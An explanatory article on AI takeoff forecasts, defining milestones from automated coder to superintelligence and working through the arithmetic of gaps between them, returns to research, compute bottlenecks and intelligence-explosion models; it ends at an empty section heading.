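# Takeoff assumptions behind the dates for superhuman coding, automated AI research and superintelligence

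## What are the milestones, and what does takeoff speed measure?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the period from an early milestone, such as the full automation of computer programming, to superintelligence, which is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The shorter that period is, the faster the takeoff. Forecasters often give a date for one milestone without stating a takeoff speed, so two people can name the same year and expect quite different takeoffs.

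Suppose two forecasters both say "2028", but one means that AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company by then, and the other means superintelligence. If the first expects takeoff to last five years, they expect superintelligence in 2033. The second must expect AI to automate coding by 2028 at the latest, and probably sooner.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published 2028 dates for both automated coding and superintelligence. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the median date for automated coding in mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A year earlier, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) had projected superintelligence for April 2028 if superhuman coding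 arrived in March 2027.

### The milestones

Most of the precise terms come from the AI Futures Project, which revised them in December 2025 when it published a new forecasting model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). The table lists the milestones in the order most forecasters expect, with three terms from other sources placed near the most similar milestones.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Who uses the term |
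|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | AI Futures Project, since December 2025 |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, much faster and in many cheap copies | Kokotajlo and Lifland, for *AI 2027* |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all the work of the best human AI researchers, so that a company no longer needs human ones | Both of the above, with different thresholds |
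| "Automated AI researcher" (near SAR) | Do AI research, at a level the phrase leaves open | OpenAI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly outdo the best human at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else | Both of the above, with different yardsticks |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project and commentators on its forecasts |
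| "AGI", artificial general intelligence (often near TED-AI) | Do almost everything, on no agreed definition | Nearly everyone |
| "Powerful AI" (near TED-AI) | Exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for long periods and run in millions of fast copies | Anthropic |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Be much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Nearly everyone, often loosely |

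Both coding milestones limit how much computing power the AI can use. An AC has to do the company's coding on 5% of the company's computing power. The same group also describes the AC as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An SC is much more demanding. On the same 5%, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A date for AC is therefore not an update of an older date for SC, even if a headline calls both "automated coding".

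An SC can implement any experiment but need not know which experiments are worth running. Most of the difference between an SC and an SAR is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The definition of SAR has also changed. In 2025, an SAR had to do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the productivity of a company's best researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. SAR forecasts made in 2025 therefore refer to a harder target than those made in 2026.

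For the SIAR the group's current model uses a formula. Let *s* be the number of standard deviations by which a researcher's skill exceeds that of the median researcher at the company. An AI is a SIAR when

*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the SIAR has to be nine above it. No company employs enough people to include anyone that far above the median, so the modellers imagine drawing unlimited researchers from parallel Earths. The definition of ASI extends the same rule to nearly all remote work, so the AI's lead over the best professional must be twice the best professional's lead over the median one. The formula is exact, but nobody can measure nine standard deviations of research skill, so people would have to use judgement to settle a dispute over whether a real system had reached that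 level.

A concrete test for TED-AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This description leaves open what such a system could automate. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research infers that powerful AI could run AI research with little or no human help, do nearly all the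 remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and handle the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If so, powerful AI is beyond SAR and at about the level of TED-AI.

OpenAI's term "automated AI researcher" doesn't specify how well the system must do the job. A system that matched the best researchers and left no work for humans would be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). One that worked at the level of an average researcher, or needed a person to set its direction, would come before an SAR.

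"AGI" is the least useful of these terms for interpreting a forecast date. The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped it, and where the group still gives AGI dates, as in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it means TED-AI. A 2023 survey of AI academics shows how much a milestone's wording can affect its date. Their median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that sound nearly alike.

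The meaning of "superintelligence" is shifting in the same way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the word for both an SAR and a TED-AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. By the definitions in the table, ASI is well beyond both SAR and TED-AI.

### How firm is the order?

Part of the order follows from the definitions. Every SC is also an AC, because it does the same work more cheaply. Coding is part of AI research, so a full SAR in the 2025 sense cannot arrive before an SC. An ASI is at least a TED-AI.

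Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be an SAR, or very close to one, leaving little or no gap between the two milestones. One of their reasons is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. This makes it difficult to guess which skill AI will acquire last. If coding comes last, a superhuman coder will have research taste from the start. They also suggest that great engineers and great scientists may share the same working habits, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know.

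The definitions also don't require SIAR to come before TED-AI. An AI could become vastly superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at law, or it could reach expert level in every field first. The AI Futures Project says that how it converts research ability to general ability is very rough. According to Tadepalli, the step from SAR to TED-AI is the one that people with later dates usually dispute, because data from fields outside AI research may be slow to collect.

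### Existing, released and in use

A new system exists first inside the company that trained it. Public release comes later, if at all, and wide use later still. The milestones above concern the first stage, so an SC exists once a company could run it on its own computers, even if nobody outside has heard of it. Redwood Research points out that employees of an AI company could tell fairly easily whether a forecast that AI would automate their research had come true, while the public might have to wait if the company kept its strongest systems to itself.

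Limits that have little to do with an AI's ability can delay its wide use. A TED-AI could do nearly any remote job, but there may not be enough chips for it to do all of them at once, and regulation could keep it out of some. A forecast that "AI will automate office work by 2030" may therefore refer to a laboratory demonstration or to a change in employment figures, and the two could be years apart. Mowshowitz lists other events that people have in mind when they give a date, including the first effects in the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

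The mode of a forecast is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode, so the same forecast can have a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal date with a median-based date from its new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group had moved its dates later, but by less than that comparison implied.

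### Three meanings of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. During takeoff, the AI reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, according to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6*. The scale is too coarse for the present debate because *AI 2027*'s takeoff of about a year and a takeoff of eight years are both moderate, though they would leave governments in very different positions. "Human-level" is also as vague a starting point as "AGI".

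In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the historical record.

One respondent to the blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* worked through the simplest case, in which AI output adds to human output without changing it. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth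 in human output would complete the doubling, so takeoff is barely slow by Christiano's test. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only about 33, and the total has risen by just a third over the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast. In this model, takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows by more than a factor of three each year.

The AI Futures Project instead forecasts the calendar time between named milestones, for example by estimating the chance that ASI follows AC within one year or within three. The following sections use "takeoff speed" in this sense, and "gap" to mean the time between any two named milestones. This measure does not depend on economic statistics, but it does require specifying the starting milestone. A year from SAR to ASI is a slower takeoff than a year from AC to ASI, because it does not include the time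 from AC to SAR.

The measures can classify the same future differently. Suppose a company builds an AC in 2028 and superintelligence follows in 2036. For most of those eight years, regulation and a chip shortage keep AI out of most workplaces, and world output grows at close to its usual rate. Then these limits ease and output doubles in a single year. Measured by the gap between milestones, this takeoff is slow, eight times as long as *AI 2027*'s. It is fast by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale, regardless of when in those years human-level AI is taken to arrive.

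The opposite combination is also possible. Ordinary AI products might double world output between 2030 and 2034, after which a company goes from AC to ASI in six months. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but very fast when measured by the gap between AC and ASI. The respondent who did the arithmetic above added that even the result of the economic test depends on how AI systems' work is valued, because they may do much of their early work inside AI research.

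### What drives progress across the gap

Forecasters divide the causes of AI progress into software and computing power, or "compute". Software progress means better algorithms and data, which yield a more capable AI from the same compute. Training compute is the compute used to produce a model. Experiment compute is what researchers have for trying out ideas, usually at small scale before the best ones go into a large training run.

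A company can apply a better algorithm to its next model almost at once, but a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore focused on software and assumed no increase in training compute during takeoff. The group's later model lets the compute supply grow. Compute for experiments matters in both cases because an AI that writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for its experiments to run.

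## What has to be assumed to turn one date into another?

A forecaster who has a date for one milestone gets the date for a later one by adding the gap between them:

later date = earlier date + gap.

The gap between two milestones depends on two further quantities. Human-only time is how long researchers would need to get from the first milestone to the second without AI help. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with AI. At a constant multiplier of 5, ten years of human-only work takes two years.

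In practice the multiplier would change along the way, because the AI that helps with the research keeps improving. A convenient assumption is that it rises exponentially with progress, so that each tenth of the work raises it by the same factor. If the multiplier starts at a and ends at b, and the milestones are H years of human-only work apart, then

gap = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula adds up the time that each small slice of the work takes at the multiplier that applies at that point. If the multiplier rises from 5x to 50x, ten years of work takes 2 × 0.9 / 2.30 = 0.78 years, or about 9 months. The first half of the work takes about 7 of those months and the second half little more than 2.

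The starting multiplier matters more than the final one because the early part of the work takes most of the time. Halving the start to 2.5x stretches the gap from 9 months to 15, while halving the end to 25x stretches it only to 12. The gap also depends on how the multiplier rises. If it climbs from 5x to 50x in equal steps instead of equal ratios, it is high for more of the work, and the gap shrinks to 6 months. The AI Futures Project later concluded that its 2025 forecast of when superhuman coding would arrive had overestimated the multipliers between the present and that milestone, partly because of a bug and partly because its method of filling them in was too optimistic.

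### The assumptions behind the rule

Human-only time, H, is how long a company with a superhuman coder would take to reach the next milestone with the same staff and chips if it were not allowed to use the coder to speed up research. No company will ever run that experiment, so H is a matter of judgement, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast relies heavily on intuition. Any estimate of H also has to allow for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. The gap is proportional to H, so two people who differ tenfold about H but agree about everything else will also differ tenfold about the gap.

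The multiplier in the formula is the speedup in software progress. It is easy to confuse with the speedup in researchers' work, which is larger because researchers have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would only double overall AI progress, and that in the AI Futures Project's model they would have to be about eight times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold speedup in software progress, because training compute also contributes. That software speedup in turn takes a four- to ninefold speedup in researchers' labour, because software progress also depends on experiment compute. Using a ninefold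 labour speedup in the formula instead of a threefold software speedup would shorten a gap of 40 months to 13.

Growth in compute adds progress that the formula leaves out. Suppose new chips contribute as much each year as unaided researchers would. At a constant 5x speedup, ten years of work then takes 20 months instead of 24. At 2x, it takes 40 months instead of 60. Compute growth therefore matters most when AI help is weak, and a forecast that ignores it will overstate the chance of a very slow takeoff. The AI Futures Project's newer model includes growing compute but not the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. One of the group's forecasters corrects for this by hand, capping many of the simulated takeoffs at between two and ten years. The forecaster also makes a quarter of them last at least six months, in case some steps of research cannot be sped up.

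Finally, the rule assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If a government halts frontier training for two years between the milestones, the gap grows by roughly two years, though the technical difficulty is unchanged. The AI Futures Project admitted in its second-quarter 2026 update that it had been unclear about this. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects regulation to slow development would put the actual dates later.

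### Medians do not add

The median length of a takeoff can differ from the sum of its stages' medians. Suppose a takeoff has two stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. Each stage has a median of one year, so the medians add up to two years. If the stages are independent, the total has a 36% chance of being two years, a 48% chance of being six and a 16% chance of being ten, so its median is six years. If a slow first stage always meant a slow second stage, the total would have a 60% chance of being two years, and its median would equal the sum of the medians.

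Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027* shows a milder version of the same effect. Their median times for the three steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about 9 months, but their median for all three steps together is 13 months. The two figures are fairly close partly because they assumed that a slow step makes the next one likely to be slow as well.

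Adding a median gap to a median first date is the same error. Means can be added, but they are of little use here. If a forecast leaves even a small chance that superintelligence takes thousands of years, that chance dominates the mean.

### The gap depends on the first date

The *AI 2027* gap is conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and so is the reasoning behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles that could prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder. An early superhuman coder would therefore be much stronger evidence that the remaining obstacles are small than one that arrived in 2032 after years of unexpected difficulty. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers also assume the staff and computing power they expected a leading company to have in 2027.

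For example, suppose a forecaster believes that automating research is either easy or hard. If it is easy, AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows a year later. If it is hard, AI automates coding in 2032 and superintelligence takes another four years. Bad news in 2027 then convinces the forecaster that it is hard. Adding five years to both original dates would put superintelligence in 2033, but the forecaster now expects it in 2036.

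A forecaster who spreads the probability over many first dates has to decide how the gap varies with them. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and the gap is equally likely to be one year or six. Those figures are compatible with very different forecasts for superintelligence:

| Link between first date and gap | Possible dates for superintelligence, equally likely | Chance by the end of 2030 |
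|---|---|---|
| Early date goes with short gap | 2029, 2040 | 50% |
| No link | 2029, 2034, 2035, 2040 | 25% |
| Early date goes with long gap | 2034, 2035 | 0% |

In the AI Futures Project's model, early dates tend to go with short gaps between milestones. Some parameters determine how much automation speeds up research both before and after superhuman coding. The modellers also assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably gains research taste quickly too.

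Kokotajlo is not sure that the link runs in this direction. If coding is automated late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed may waste a lot of it. Both would leave room for very rapid improvement afterwards. In the table, reversing the link removes any chance of superintelligence by 2030.

Forecasters can avoid these errors by simulating the whole path many times and reading the later date directly from the results. If they disagree with the model about the first date, they can change how much each simulated path counts. The forecaster who capped the takeoff lengths also did this, cutting the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Paths with an early automated coder then count for slightly less, and those that reach it after January 2035 count for about twice as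 much. Each path keeps its own gap between the two dates, so the reweighting preserves the link between the first date and the gap.

### A forecast that stops at research automation

Some models give only the first date. One is the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It also doesn't use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa objected that one uncertain parameter in the larger model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*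 that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Two equations make up the model. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

rate of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher β means improvements become harder to find at a faster rate. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. But extra labour has steeply diminishing returns. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output by a factor of only about 2.5.

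The second equation turns better AI into more automation:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v,

where E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads beyond that. Depending on v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes somewhere between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in C × S.

Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, equivalent to having 1.33 to 2 times as much labour, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. These inputs were mostly educated guesses. The model's median date for 99% automation is given as late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 in the discussion. The date depends most on β and v, and would fall after 2036 only if both were unfavourable. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman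 AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa says the model covers the time until research is automated, not the takeoff afterwards. It does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so it cannot represent an AI that speeds up research by choosing better experiments than any human would. Automation in the model also approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so people always have some of the work left to do. Kwa notes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research taste makes research many times more efficient. Adding *AI 2027*'s gap of about a year to get superintelligence in 2033 would be a mistake, because that gap starts from a different milestone and is conditional on a date five years earlier.

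The model's starting point soon looked too low. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone were making researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as fast, although some METR colleagues disagreed with the analysis. Making each researcher 2.5 times as fast helps more than having 2.5 times as many researchers, so the change since February is larger than it appears from the figures. Kwa also put compute growth at threefold a year.

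METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI. Cotra infers that AI may now be making the company's researchers about ten times as fast, but calls the figure very uncertain. In the February model, even a tenfold increase in the amount of labour corresponds to 90% automation. The model reaches that level around the start of 2029, assuming the midpoints of Kwa's ranges and growth at the January 2026 rate. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached it more than two years earlier than the model predicts, and 2032 is probably too late for 99% automation.

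The AI Futures Project has since adopted a similar approach to the first date, giving most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo started from a speedup of 2x and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20x, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Like Kwa's model, this calculation doesn't estimate the gap between the first date and the later ones. To estimate that gap, the group still has to model what happens once AI takes over choosing experiments.

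## Does progress accelerate or stall once AI does the research?

Once a company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), its research workforce grows whenever its software improves. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, without any new chips or people, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If each round takes longer, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

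The first round alone could be a large jump. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggests that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be driving today's biggest innovations in AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 20 million AI researchers could replace them, with a tenfold margin of error either way, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that AI models have used on research tasks lasting up to a working day.

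Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which works against the loop. For example, a company can gain only once from removing duplicated text from its training data.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest between more researchers and harder problems with an equation:

growth rate of S = A × L^λ × S^−β.

S is software efficiency, L is research labour and A sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. As in Kwa's model, the exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

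While people do the research, progress stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. L^λ then has to grow as fast as S^β, so each doubling of labour goes with λ/β doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β.

After an SAR arrives, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S. Replacing L with S in the equation gives

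growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β).

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each of five doublings takes when λ is 1 and the first takes 4 months.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
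| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 39.5 |

Daniel Eth and Davidson show the same dynamics with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ. With r still at 1.5 but λ at 0.5, the five doublings take 16 months instead of 13.

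### Estimates of r

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the explosion, with a central value for r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI had found about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of research effort. They raised this figure because better training methods also make each AI researcher more capable, then lowered it, partly because compute for experiments would stop growing in an explosion driven by software alone.

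They also assumed that automating research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that returns would diminish as software approached its limits. On these assumptions, they gave a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of growing compute. The adjustments to r rest largely on judgement, and the loop would stall over a good part of the range.

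*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If important ideas came from neighbouring fields whose workforce grew at a different rate, the estimates are inaccurate.

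Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, calculated how much these figures would speed up progress. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but economists usually cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. However, the calculation leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

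Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the years they cover, so some gains credited to better ideas may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. This dependence would make the true r lower when compute is fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those would make r higher.

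A further problem with treating software progress as simply adding more researchers is that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models (Tadepalli, 2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for humans to finish the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks. In this model, an intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

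Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. An explosion occurs in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

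The efficiency estimate is the relevant one for the gap after SAR, because an SAR can by definition do every research task. That estimate is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion less likely.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether recursive self-improvement was already sustaining itself before full automation. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without additional inputs. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points, and its staff reported working up to four times as productively. That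 works out to about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold and probably an overestimate.

The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year. If that estimate is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence of what will happen once an SAR exists.

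### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A company can run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allow. Even if that number is vast, a shortage of compute for experiments could slow their work, because chips can't be copied like software. Critics of *AI 2027* make a related argument based on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the whole process.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the objection through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour makes up for fixed compute, and an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share of the contribution to research. If labour and compute contribute equally, an r of 1.5 is reduced to 0.75, and progress slows. If σ is below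 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the more easily compute can replace staff, the more a company should shift towards it. Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

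That calculation treats all research compute alike. But if ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The result fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

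The data are too weak to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The favourable result also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

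One reply to the objection is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models. But a one-off gain only raises the limit on research effort. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to become steadily better at extrapolating, or their research taste would have to keep improving, as it does in the AI Futures Project's newer model. They might also find more efficient ways to run experiments, or pursue ideas that need few experiments.

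Chips may also limit how much a discovery improves capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which a better algorithm helps only up to a level set by the compute used for training. Beyond that level, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capabilities wouldn't improve until the company had more chips. They take the idea from research suggesting that recent algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones.

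AI companies could settle much of this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Until someone does either, the compute bottleneck is a serious reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but existing estimates can't show that it would prevent one.

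### How short can each round become?

Taken literally, the equation allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time when r is above 1. In the example with r at 1.5, they would all happen within about 19 months. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. A real loop has steps, such as designing a model, training it and putting it to work, and each takes time. Ord calls the length of one full loop the "generation time". Unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each loop adds.

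Large training runs can now take three months or more, while the fifth doubling in the example takes only 1.6 months. Companies can shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but the loop probably has some minimum length. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the loop reached that minimum, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and level off as software approached its limits.

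A minimum generation time would lengthen the gap, but the gap could still be short. If each generation takes at least a month and at most doubles software efficiency, then with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 4 months, twenty doublings take 29 months rather than the 19 they would take without these limits.

### What growing compute adds

Assuming fixed compute helps isolate the effect of software, but companies will keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every 7 months. More chips can run more AI researchers even if the software stays the same.

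This makes a large difference when r is below 1. Suppose the AI workforce grows in proportion to both software efficiency and the number of chips, and a company's chips double every 7 months. With r at 0.7, the five doublings from the earlier table take 16 months instead of 39.5. Progress no longer fades, and software efficiency settles into doubling about every 3 months. With r at 1.5, where progress would accelerate even without more chips, the same five doublings take 8.5 months instead of 13. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 26 months to less than 8.

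If experiments are the bottleneck, new chips help by letting a company run more experiments. The benefit disappears if the company's largest training runs grow at the same rate as its chip supply, because it can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Chip growth could also slow for lack of power or money, or because of local opposition to data centres, which stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

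AI could also help produce the chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a loop in which AI improves chip technology as well as software, and a "full-stack" loop that also includes chip production. These loops might start more gradually than the software loop, but they could still become very fast even if the software loop died out. More capable AI also earns revenue that pays for more compute. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of such loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration alone can cause it together. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Davidson and others also finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

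### What each case means for the gap between SAR and ASI

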